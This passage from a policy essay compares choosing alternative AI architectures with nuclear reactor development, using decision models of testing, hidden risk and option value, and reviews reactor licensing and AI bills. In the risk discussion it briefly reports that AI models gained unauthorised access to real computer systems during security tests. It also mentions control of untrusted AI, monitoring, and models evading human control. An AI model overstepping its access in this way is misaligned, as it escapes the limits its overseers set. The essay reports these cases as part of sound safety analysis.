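Taken literally, this would make it impossible to choose between approaches, because nobody can spend trillions of dollars on every rival. But a funder can learn a lot from how quickly a design improves. Suppose design A starts at 10 errors per 100 questions and makes 10% fewer each time its computing budget grows tenfold. Design B starts at 15 and makes 20% fewer with each tenfold increase.

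| Computing budget | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 6.1 |

A funder who stops at a budget of 100 will have seen B lose three times while catching up. Those three tests of B cost 111 units in total, about 1% of the cost of the first test that B wins, so a funder can afford to try many rivals this way.

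The method fails if the trend changes at larger scales, or if B does badly because nobody has worked out how to engineer it properly. Backpropagation had little practical use for decades until faster computers and better engineering made it the basis of modern AI, and small tests in the 1980s might not have predicted that. But people remember backpropagation because it succeeded, and many other ideas were presumably neglected for good reason.

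### How AI research has changed direction before

AI researchers have abandoned leading methods several times. In the 1950s they used symbolic logic, and in the 1980s they built expert systems, which encoded specialists' knowledge and rules of thumb. Machine learning replaced both as the main approach. In deep learning, transformers overtook the previous leaders in both language and vision within about five years of their invention in 2017. That would not have happened if the field had been strongly locked in to a particular kind of network.

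But the move to transformers was easy. They run on GPUs and learn by backpropagation, so researchers could keep their chips, software and most of their skills. Suitable hardware for neural networks themselves took decades to arrive. A new kind of network can therefore probably spread within a few years, whereas a method that needs different chips could take much longer.

An older idea can also return as part of a hybrid. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with tree search, a traditional way of exploring possible moves. Guaranteed Safe AI's checkers and LawZero's guardrail could similarly come into use alongside the systems they supervise, without replacing them.

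More flexible chips would make larger changes easier. Deep learning could use GPUs because Nvidia had made them programmable enough for scientific work. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg want designers to make AI chips more flexible again, and suggest using AI to search for new combinations of chips and algorithms. They also set out the opposing view, that deep learning won fairly because it made the best use of growing computing power. The same view holds that a common type of chip lets ideas compete on more equal terms, but this is true only of ideas that suit the chip.

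AI is also reducing the cost of writing software, as the zlib rewrite showed, so building a toolkit for an unusual architecture should be much cheaper than in 2022. Mabrok thinks AI could help researchers explore neglected ideas, but warns that it could also amplify lock-in. A model trained mostly on papers about neural networks may well generate more ideas based on neural networks.

### What a small share of research shows

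Only two of the 80 company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues reviewed were about safety by design. A share this small can mean that a subject is new, rather than that neural networks have crowded out the alternatives. Some work on neural networks was just as rare. The 80 papers included one on "model organisms", which are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately build to misbehave so that they can study them, and none on controlling untrusted AI, which means limiting the harm a system can do even if it has bad intentions. Within a year, Google DeepMind's safety plan included monitoring for that purpose.

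A small share also does not show that safety by design is unpromising. Delaney and colleagues thought that it would attract little public attention, that regulators could not easily require it, and that it would do little to make products more useful while existing methods kept improving. Companies would therefore have neglected it even if it was likely to work in the long run.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that companies would give safety by design a tiny share if it were unpromising, and an 85% chance if it were promising. Someone who started out undecided and then learned that its share is tiny should put the chance that it is unpromising at only 53%.

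The decisions of organisations that wanted an alternative to succeed are better evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was for years one of the main supporters of agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically so that people can design AI on firmer principles. The institute moved away from this work after becoming "increasingly pessimistic" about it producing significant results in time. ARIA also gave up on specialised AI systems.

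Neither organisation had a language-model business to protect, so their doubts count for more than a company's lack of interest. But both decisions were partly about time, which is short because mainstream AI is well funded and improving quickly. Investment in the leading approach can therefore make a rival unpromising even if it takes no researchers or funding from that rival.

The most likely explanation differs between alternatives. A lack of suitable chips has probably held back spiking networks, which is close to what Arthur means by lock-in. Agent foundations' own supporters lost confidence in it. It is too early to tell for Scientist AI, because nobody has built the full system.

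A lack of money should not prevent a first serious test of Scientist AI. The $300 million that Canada and Germany may provide is less than a ten-thousandth of the commitments in Bloomberg's count, but it is several times the AI Security Institute's fund for alignment projects. If LawZero's design performs badly in well-funded tests, lack of promise will explain its small share better than crowding out does. If the design improves quickly and LawZero still cannot raise the money for a larger version, that will be much stronger evidence of crowding out than any count of papers.

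## What changes when the unknown is risk and not only cost

A well-funded test of Scientist AI would show whether the design works, but it could miss dangers that appear only after people rely on the system. The argument from delay barely covers such dangers, because it is about unproven reactors being late and expensive. Economists have a rule for deciding when an expensive long shot is worth testing, but a hidden danger can reverse the result.

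### When to test the long shot first

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) describes an organisation that wants a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop one or both of two technologies, but it will use only one.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Research cost | 15 | 20 |
| Research time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Saving | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |

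The organisation should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky and has a higher average saving. With interest at 10% a period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha, because the organisation then needs to develop alpha only if omega fails.

Weitzman's rule gives each option a reservation value, *z*. This is the guaranteed payoff that would make a searcher indifferent between accepting it and testing the option. If a test costs *c* and the option turns out to be worth *X*, then, ignoring interest,

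*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

where E means the average over all possible outcomes. The searcher tests the option with the highest *z* first, and stops after finding something worth more than the *z* of every untested option.

Suppose an existing option is worth 5, and an unproven one is worth 20 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. A test to find out whether the unproven option works costs 2. These figures and the later variations on them are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones for reactors or AI. The rule gives 2 = 0.2 × (20 − *z*), so *z* is 10. Because this is more than 5, a funder should test the unproven option first and use the existing one if the test fails. This plan is worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 − 2, or 6, compared with 5 for using the existing option without testing the other.

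The rule has limits that favour existing options. An organisation that can afford only one project should choose alpha. Weitzman also noted that a firm deadline shifts the best plan towards less risky options. And if an option earns returns while the search continues, it may be best to start with a cheap, low-risk project, even if it is unlikely to be the final choice. For this reason, a government could build wind farms while it funds reactor research.

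### Unknown costs and detectable dangers

In the example, a test is worth up to 3, because it has a one in five chance of improving on the existing option by 15. If the test is equally likely to cost 1 or 5, it costs 3 on average, and a funder that has to finish it gains nothing. But a funder that finds out after spending 1 whether the test needs another 4 can stop if it does. Half the time, the test costs only 1 and the plan is worth 7. The other half, the funder returns to the existing option and is left with 4. The average is 5.5, compared with 5 for using the existing option from the start, so the test is worth starting.

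Weitzman's model does not cover projects that can be stopped partway, but they matter a great deal here. A half-built reactor generates no electricity, and the money spent on it is gone. AI research is usually easier to stop, and its early results are more likely to be useful elsewhere.

A danger that the test always detects doesn't change the value of testing first. Suppose one unproven design in twenty would do 200 of damage if anyone used it. The funder would reject that design like any other failure, so testing first is still worth 6. The severity of bad outcomes doesn't affect Weitzman's *z*, because a searcher never has to accept one.

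That reasoning holds only if people run the test. If a funder used the same option untested, the option's expected value would fall from 4 to −6. Doval (2017) found in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* that letting searchers take an option without inspecting it can change both the best order of tests and the best time to stop. An AI developer can skip a test more easily than a reactor builder, who needs a licence.

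Tests can also do harm. Weitzman's model can include a chance that an investigation causes a catastrophic accident, which wipes out all rewards and ends the search. If the accident also caused a further loss of 200, the test in the example would be worth running only if its chance of causing one was below about 0.5%. Claude models have already gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, so any decision to test a capable AI system should account for possible harm from the test itself.

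### Dangers that appear only in use

Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons because these gases were neither flammable nor very toxic. Laboratory tests for flammability and toxicity could not have shown that the gases would damage the ozone layer after decades of worldwide use.

Suppose an unproven option that passes its test still has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 200, which no test can detect. This expected loss of 10 reduces the value of a success from 20 to 10. Testing first is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 4, which is less than the 5 from the existing option, so the funder should use the existing option.

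But this comparison assumes that the existing option has no hidden danger. If it causes the same loss with probability *q*, it is worth 5 − 200*q*. Testing the new option first is worth 4 − 160*q*, because the funder still falls back on the existing one four times in five. If *q* exceeds 2.5%, testing the new option first is worth more than deploying the existing one.

The gap between the two risks matters more here than the size of either. If the funder must deploy something, the test is worth running as long as the new option's hidden risk is less than 2.5 percentage points higher than the existing option's.

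However, the funder may not have to deploy either option. The existing option is worth 0 when *q* is 2.5%, and it does more harm than good when *q* is higher. The table adds the choice of deploying neither, which is also worth 0.

| Hidden risk of existing option | Deploy existing | Test new, or else use existing | Test new, or else use the better of existing and neither | Deploy neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
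| 0% | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −5 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the new option looks better than the existing one only because the existing one is so bad. Testing the new option is worth the same as deploying neither, but only if its hidden risk is exactly 5%. At 4%, testing would be worth 0.4, and at 6% the funder should deploy neither.

Studying the existing option may be better still. Suppose its 5% risk is an average of two equally likely possibilities, no risk and a 10% risk, and a study costing 1 would show which is true. The funder would deploy the option only if the study found no risk, in which case the option would be worth 5. The expected value is therefore 2.5, or 1.5 after the cost of the study, which is more than any choice in the last row. An unknown danger in today's AI is a reason to fund research on today's AI as well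 as to look for alternatives.

Deploying neither technology would have a different value in energy than in AI, because old coal and gas plants would keep running, whereas in AI it would mean going without a new system. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, argues for this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* on the grounds that safety progress takes time, and developers who lack that time before building the next generation could lose everything. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reports the opposing argument that safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pathogens. On that view, waiting has risks too. A single funder also cannot make everyone else deploy neither.

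### The hidden risks of reactors and of today's AI

Critics of new reactors also object to their safety risks. Sodium coolant burns in air and reacts violently with water, and in some large fast reactors the chain reaction speeds up if the sodium boils. Supporters reply that sodium carries heat away well and needs no high pressure, so leaking coolant would not turn explosively into steam as water can in a light water reactor. Developers of high-temperature gas reactors argue that coated fuel particles reduce the need for a strong containment building. Critics answer that safety would then depend heavily on the quality of billions of particles.

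People also disagree about whether newer reactor designs would increase the risk of nuclear weapons spreading. Natrium and X-energy's reactor would both use uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, whereas most light water reactors use less than 5%. Enriching natural uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%, a typical level for weapons. Fast reactors can also produce plutonium, although supporters point out that they can consume it too.

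A country has to decide on a new reactor design before operating experience can show how likely a meltdown is. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a design melts its core less than once in 10,000 years, operators would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. Ontario's four small reactors would take 7,500 years to accumulate that many. Regulators therefore rely on calculations about pumps, valves and fuel, which can leave out a way of failing that nobody has thought of. So a new reactor has some hidden risk, in the sense of the worked example, as well as an unknown cost.

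Familiar technologies have hidden risks too. Light water reactors were already the leading type when the AEC's task force reported that molten fuel could breach a large reactor's containment. The danger had grown as reactors got larger.

Something similar could be true of AI if more capable models can do more harm and are harder to monitor. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled a technology whose damage is large and proportional to its productivity. In their model, faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. The result depends on that assumption about damage, which they did not try to measure.

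The important question is whether harm grows faster than benefit. If the benefit of each generation of AI doubles, from 5 to 10 to 20, and its expected harm also doubles, from 2 to 4 to 8, each generation is worth more than the last. If expected harm instead quadruples, from 2 to 8 to 32, the three generations are worth 3, 2 and −12, and the first two would give little warning of the loss from the third.

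### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Hatz collects the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. AI is used throughout the economy, is easier to hide, and is developing quickly in an unpredictable direction. Private companies play a larger part in its development, and people disagree more about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because we learn something by finding that a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI.

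For hidden risks, the most important difference between reactors and AI systems is that AI systems are copies of one another. If 1,000 reactors each have a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, and the accidents are independent, there is about a 10% chance of at least one accident but almost no chance of hundreds. A thousand copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so the same unusual situation could make all of them fail in one week.

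Copying also makes repairs easier when a developer runs a model on its own computers. The developer can correct or withdraw every copy within hours, while a utility may need years to modify its reactors. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining a downloadable model to give far more help with making pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Whether a mistake is reversible can therefore depend as much on how a developer releases a system as on the system's architecture.

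### Research and deployment are separate decisions

A hidden danger does no harm until somebody deploys the technology. Suppose the new option's hidden risk is 20%, so even a design that passes its test is worth −20. A funder that controls deployment would keep using the existing option and lose only the 2 it spent on research. If a company would deploy any design that passes its test, society loses 7 on average, which is the 2 spent on research plus 5 for the one in five chance of replacing an option worth 5 with one worth −20.

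Under reactor licensing, a successful experiment does not entitle anyone to run a power station. A funder of new AI architectures might try to separate the decision to experiment from the decision to deploy in the same way, through contracts or by controlling access to the results.

Research that makes today's models safer can also lead to harmful deployment. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls one way this could happen the "dangerous valley". Suppose that releasing a model earns its developer 5, and that an accident would cost society 200, of which the developer would bear 20. The developer will release the model if the chance of an accident is below 25%, but the release benefits society only if the chance is below 2.5%. Research that reduces the risk from 30% to 10% would therefore persuade the developer to release the model, leaving society with an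 expected net loss of 15 instead of no loss.

More research could get the model across the valley, or a regulator could block the release. Guest and colleagues also warn that alignment work may advance capabilities more than safeguards, create false confidence, or make a system more obedient to someone who wants to misuse it. They think funders can manage these problems well enough for alignment work to be highly beneficial overall. They advise public funders to choose work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness, since companies will pay for usefulness anyway.

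Nielsen is much more pessimistic. Training on human feedback began as safety research, and it made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, governments and the press to accept. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen hopes to be wrong, but fears that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or a similar disaster more likely.

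ChatGPT is good evidence that a safety technique can speed up adoption, but not of how much sooner adoption came as a result. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make chatbots less offensive, and might soon have found another way to do it. Nielsen's deeper objection is that even a perfectly controlled system gives dangerous power to whoever controls it. That objection applies just as much to a safer architecture that is capable enough to be useful.

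Two of the works that Hatz reviews concern when to do safety research. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race in which investing in safety can increase the overall danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Ord drew the opposite lesson from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Because secrets leak and rivals stay close behind, a developer that left safety research until powerful AI was nearly ready would have very little time for it. Postponing the research could therefore be as dangerous as speeding up AI.

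### The value of waiting

When a decision cannot be undone, there is a reason to wait even if going ahead looks worthwhile on average. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and separate work by Claude Henry in the same decade analysed the development of natural areas that nobody could later restore. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more.

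If a technology is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 over its lifetime, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use, deploying it now is worth 1 on average. If a year's delay would reveal which kind it is but reduce the good outcome from 10 to 9, waiting is worth 4.5 on average, because the technology would be deployed only if it turned out to be good. The delay loses an average of 0.5 in benefits but avoids an average of 4 in harm.

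Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, point to low-emission energy as a case where managing the timing of technologies reduced harm. But people learn about a danger from delay only if they can detect it before deployment. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, made this objection to proposals for delaying AI and compared "lab learning", where time alone reveals harm, with learning that requires real use.

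Suppose, in a simple version of Gans's model, that a system brings benefits of 1 a year and has a 40% chance of also doing 3 of damage a year. In the first year it is worth −0.2 on average. But full use reveals whether the system is harmful, and a society that can then withdraw it will keep it for a second year only if it is harmless. If a benefit next year counts for 90% of one today, the second year is worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Adopting the system is worth 0.34 in total, so society should use it to learn whether it is harmful.

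If society cannot withdraw the system, the same choice is worth −0.38, so society should not adopt it. If the chance of harm falls to 30%, the best irreversible plan is to start at about 60% of full scale and expand only if no damage appears. *Information and the concept of option value* likewise found that some conclusions about option value change when a developer can choose how much to build.

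The objection is serious, but it supports limited use more than full release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, treats a pilot project as a way to learn without committing to full deployment. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combined learning from use with learning from the passage of time. They proved that, whatever the company knows about the technology, a regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the company can scale it up and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. But even a cautious expansion may not reveal a danger that appears only above a certain scale.

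Irreversibility can also be a reason not to wait. The OECD notes that investment costs may be irreversible too, as when a fishing company buys boats that have no other use. Carbon dioxide emitted during a delay stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and each year of investment in one AI paradigm can make another harder to adopt. Option value therefore justifies continuing research on alternatives as well as delaying their deployment, but the research is justified only for alternatives promising enough to repay its cost.

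### When nobody knows the odds

The worked example gives every danger a probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. An insurer can use past records to estimate how many houses will burn down next year, but nobody has comparable records for an AI architecture that does not yet exist.

One response to uncertainty is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If deploying either technology could cause a loss of 200, this rule means deploying neither, however unlikely the loss. It would rule out technologies people already use as well as new ones.

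A more moderate approach gives each danger a range of probabilities and judges an option by its worst average within that range. Suppose the hidden risk is between 0 and 2% for the existing option and between 0 and 10% for a new option that has passed its test. At worst, the existing option is worth 1 and the new one 0, so the funder should use the existing option, even though the new one could be worth 20. If the existing option's risk could be as high as 4%, it would be worth −3 at worst, and the funder should not deploy it.

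Experience with an existing technology favours it even when that experience does not show the technology is safer, because it narrows the range of how risky the technology could be. Operators who run the same type of reactor for decades benefit from this. AI developers benefit less, because each new model can do things that earlier models could not.

The main objection to Knight's distinction is that a funder has to act anyway, and every action implies a view of the odds. In the original example, a funder that refuses to test the new option behaves as if its hidden risk were at least 2.5 percentage points higher than the existing option's. Stating that threshold lets critics challenge it, even if nobody can estimate the risk precisely.

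For AI, risk estimates may be too far apart for a threshold to be of much use. Forecasts of its most extreme dangers have differed by a factor of about 100. If the new option's hidden risk is 0.1% and the existing option has none, the funder should test first, which is worth almost 6. If the hidden risk is 10%, the funder would keep the existing option even after a successful test, so the test would waste 2. Research that narrows the range of estimates could be worth more than building either option.

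Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit does not solve this problem. It protects a regulator that does not know what a company has learned or how much the company cares about harm to others, but it assumes that both start with the same estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous.

### Putting safer technologies first

Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggest that funders consider the order in which technologies arrive, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. Funders should speed up technologies that reduce risk and, where possible, delay those that increase it. A funder can do this without knowing exactly how large a danger is, as long as it knows which technologies reduce it.

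Sandberg distinguishes safety technologies, which modify a dangerous technology, from substitutes, which provide the same benefits with less risk. Carbon capture on a coal plant is a safety technology, and a solar farm is a substitute for the plant. By analogy, training on human feedback is a safety technology for today's AI, while Scientist AI is meant to be a partial substitute. The principle supports both, so it does not by itself determine how to divide a budget between them.

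Sandberg's conditions for success are more helpful, but they favour different choices. Research is most likely to solve a problem when it improves an existing, standardised technology, since entirely new tools may arrive too late or never. That favours today's safety techniques. But we often learn the most from early research on a neglected subject, which favours small grants for alternatives.

Security engineers also prefer protection that is built in from the start. Sandberg's example is the electronic locks that the United States began to require on nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The armed forces resented the locks and for many years did not fully implement them. Protection added late to an AI system could meet similar resistance if it made the system slower or less useful.

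The objection to differential technology development is that people often cannot tell which technologies reduce risk. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that Bostrom's original paper recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help control the dangers of nanotechnology. Few people worried about AI would now call superintelligence a safety technology. A missile shield is also hard to classify, since a country that feels protected may be more willing to attack first.

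Sandbrink and colleagues accept that their principle works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, and they think both are sometimes possible. Sandberg expects the principle to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict, a description that fits AI better than reactors.

Nielsen recommends that independent assessors with different backgrounds regularly review whether a line of work still reduces risk. Sandberg sees an advantage in having many separate funders, because a useful safety project needs only one of them to recognise its value. But a harmful project can also get funded if just one funder misjudges it, and this becomes more likely as more funders decide independently.

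## How rules and public funding favour existing or unproven options

Governments can favour one technology over another without judging which is better. A regulation that describes the leading design's equipment suits that design, and a subsidy for finished products goes to companies that already have them.

### Rules that suit one kind of reactor

Regulators call rules about equipment prescriptive and rules about results performance-based. A prescriptive rule might require every reactor to have pumps that can flood the core with water within 30 seconds of a leak. A light water reactor needs such pumps anyway, but they would be dangerous in a sodium-cooled reactor, so its developer would have to request an exemption and show that some other system does the same job. If a performance-based rule instead limited the chance of a large release of radioactivity to one in a million a year, both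 developers would face the same requirement.

Until 2026, American developers had two main ways to license a power reactor. Under Part 50 of the federal regulations, a developer gets a construction permit first and an operating licence later, while Part 52 combines the two steps. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that both largely suit the big light water plants of the current fleet, and that many advanced designs do not fit neatly into either. Light water reactors gained their lead through the Navy and the turnkey contracts rather than licensing rules, but the rules made switching harder because developers of other designs had to argue about requirements that made little sense for them.

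Congress has twice tried to reduce this disadvantage. In 2019 it ordered the NRC to write a licensing framework for any type of reactor. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 dealt mainly with the expense and speed of licensing. It cut fees for advanced reactors, offered the first recipient of a permit a prize equal to those fees, and changed the NRC's mission statement so that regulation would "not unnecessarily limit" nuclear power. Critics objected to the new mission, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that the law would increase the risk to people living downwind of reactors.

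Part 53, the licensing framework that Congress ordered in 2019, took effect on 29 April 2026. The NRC expects the framework's safety standards to work for any technology, and it lets developers complete licensing in stages. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the new route is optional and that Parts 50 and 52 remain available.

### Neutral rules still demand evidence

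A performance-based rule applies the same limit to every design, but developers have to prove that their designs meet it. New designs lack the decades of operating records that light water reactors have, so their developers rely on calculations. In *UCS Perspectives on NRC Licensing of Advanced Reactors and Fuels*, Lyman (2021) argued that the missing operating evidence had to come from prototypes. In the 1990s, NRC staff had expected prototype tests for both sodium-cooled and high-temperature gas reactors, and wanted the gas reactor prototype built at an isolated site.

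Lyman argues that older experimental reactors are a poor substitute for testing the new designs, which differ too much from them. TerraPower's Natrium, for example, would produce more than 13 times as much heat as the sodium-cooled American experimental reactor EBR-II. Lyman therefore wanted the first Natrium and X-energy units to have leak-tight containment buildings, emergency diesel generators and active emergency cooling, all of which are familiar from light water plants. Equipment rules that seem biased towards light water reactors can be sensible precautions until somebody has tested the alternative.

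The older rules also may not have been the main obstacle. TerraPower and X-energy applied under Part 50, and both now have construction permits. X-energy's customer still has not decided whether to build, and TerraPower has lost its lead contractor. A better licensing rule would not have solved either problem.

Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes a proposed rule that would let applicants reuse approvals and tests from the Departments of Energy and War. This would avoid duplicate work, and could also give a reactor that the military chose for a remote base an easier path to the civilian market. Light-water reactors got their start in roughly the same way.

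### Which AI systems the rules cover

Reactor regulations burdened unfamiliar designs, but AI rules tend to err by leaving them unregulated. A law that identifies dangerous AI systems by how much computing went into training them can fail to cover an unfamiliar design at all.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is already law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) discusses how the state should implement it. The statute applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). The July version of the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in Congress, used the same threshold (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

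That version also sets financial thresholds. A developer would have to publish a safety framework only if, over three years, it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million. An assessment by a licensed independent evaluator would be required only if spending exceeded $10 billion and revenue exceeded $5 billion. LawZero has been promised a few hundred million dollars, so it would have neither duty, regardless of what it built.

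This makes it easier for a small organisation to try an alternative architecture, but the exemption does not depend on whether the architecture is safe. If a new design needed a hundredth of the computing that today's models need for the same abilities, a system as capable as a 10²⁷-operation model would take 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. Under the July text, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. The brain-like systems that worry Byrnes might run on modest hardware, and could fall well below the threshold.

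The European Union's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can adjust that threshold and can also designate a model below it because of its abilities or reach.

### Duties about methods and duties about results

Some duties in these rules make sense only for large trained models. The July FRONTIER text would require developers to protect their model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" practices for reducing risk. Since those practices developed around language models, a company that relied on mathematical proofs might have to spend time explaining why it used different ones.

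Other parts of the bill concern results, regardless of a model's architecture. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, by one of several routes, such as a cyberattack or a model evading human control. It also tries to stop evaluators from relying on outdated methods, since they would lose their licence if new technology made their methods obsolete.

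The EU law requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but leaves the choice of method largely open. Most of the examples in its voluntary code of practice are current techniques, such as filtering training data and training a model to refuse certain requests, but they also include methods that provide quantitative safety guarantees, ARIA's original aim.

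Two newer American proposals go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. Although neither proposal inherently favours one architecture, evaluators know how to test language models and would have to invent tests for anything else. An approval system could therefore delay a new design for the same reason reactor licensing did.

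The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability is largely neutral between technologies, because a company pays for the harm however its system works. It would give safer architectures a financial advantage, like the one that the Price-Anderson Act reduced for safer reactors.

| Rule | Status | Assumes large trained models | Any architecture could meet it |
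|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Presumption of risk based on training operations | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Examples such as training a model to refuse requests | Quantitative safety guarantees as an accepted method |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Duty to manage catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER (July text) | Bill | Same threshold, protection of weights, accepted practices | Definition of catastrophic risk by deaths and damage |
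| MONITOR | Bill | Depends on the tests for approval | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI | Discussion draft | Possible limits on inputs to development | Liability, limits on the growth of capabilities |

The SAFE AI Act, in the last row, would let a federal centre restrict either how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to developing frontier models, and these limits could have very different effects. Limiting computing power would slow today's paradigm and give companies a reason to look for designs that need less of it. Limiting capabilities would not create that incentive, but it would require reliable measurements of capability, which METR has found increasingly hard to make.

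Congress has not passed any of the three bills. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the July version to two committees, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Congresswoman Sara Jacobs presents the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Act will need to adapt, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, it would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

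### How the form of funding matters

Funding can favour existing or unproven options through the timing of payments alone.

| Instrument | When the government pays | Who bears the loss if a project fails | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment support | For each unit of output | Mostly the company | Products that already work |
| Research grant | Before the result | The government | Early ideas |
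| Shared-cost demonstration | In instalments | Both | Designs that are almost ready to build |
| Prize | After success | The company | Developers with money of their own |

Guaranteed prices for wind power support deployment, and they did a great deal to make wind cheap, but they don't help a company that has only a promising design. The ADVANCE Act's prize has a similar drawback, because a reactor developer has to raise the money for an application before it can win. The prize reimburses the regulator's fees, which are small compared with the cost of building a plant.

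A shared-cost demonstration can limit losses if the funder is willing to stop. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 25% chance of success. A government that commits to paying half will spend 50. Suppose instead that a first stage costs 20 and has a 60% chance of revealing that the project will fail, in which case it stops. Otherwise, the project continues to a second stage that costs 80 and has a 62.5% chance of success. The overall chance of success is still 25%, but the expected total cost falls to 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 52, and the government's half falls to 26.

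The saving disappears if nobody dares to stop the project after a bad first stage.

### The American reactor demonstrations

The US Department of Energy created the Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program in 2020 to get new designs built. The department chose TerraPower and X-energy for the two main projects, gave each an initial $80 million, and planned to contribute about $3.2 billion over seven years if Congress provided the money. The companies had to match the federal contribution. In 2021, an infrastructure law provided almost $2.5 billion. The programme also gave smaller awards to less mature designs.

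Congress wanted both reactors to start up by 2027, which Lyman called unrealistic at the time. Both are now several years behind schedule. Their construction permits and TerraPower's excavation work are real progress for designs that had existed only on paper for decades, but neither project has yet reached the stage that would show whether its reactor works or what it costs.

An AI funder can learn more from Lyman's objection to the form of the programme than from the delay. Because the companies had to raise half the money, they planned commercial plants that would earn revenue. TerraPower's chief executive said in 2021 that this revenue would be a big part of the private investment. But a plant that has to sell electricity is poorly suited to long safety tests, since its owner loses money whenever the plant shuts down. Lyman wanted the NRC to decide early which tests the first units needed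 and what extra protection they should have during testing.

A government that shared the cost of a new AI architecture could create the same conflict. If the developer needed money from customers to pay its share, it would be under pressure to release the system before finishing the tests.

### Public money for alternative kinds of AI

Few public programmes explicitly divide their money between today's AI models and alternatives. The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund, organises its research by discipline. Its topics range from tests of AI monitoring to complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs. Some of the theory could apply to any architecture, so the fund partly hedges against a change of architecture, but it reserves no money for replacing neural networks.

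Carchidi (2026) makes a more direct proposal in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, published by the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank. Carchidi recommends that the National Science Foundation spend $80 million to $100 million over five years on one research institute to develop neuro-symbolic AI (hybrids like AlphaProof) for a single application. Carchidi also recommends that federal agencies coordinate a separate $1.5 billion of investment in such systems over the same period, starting with $200 million in the first year.

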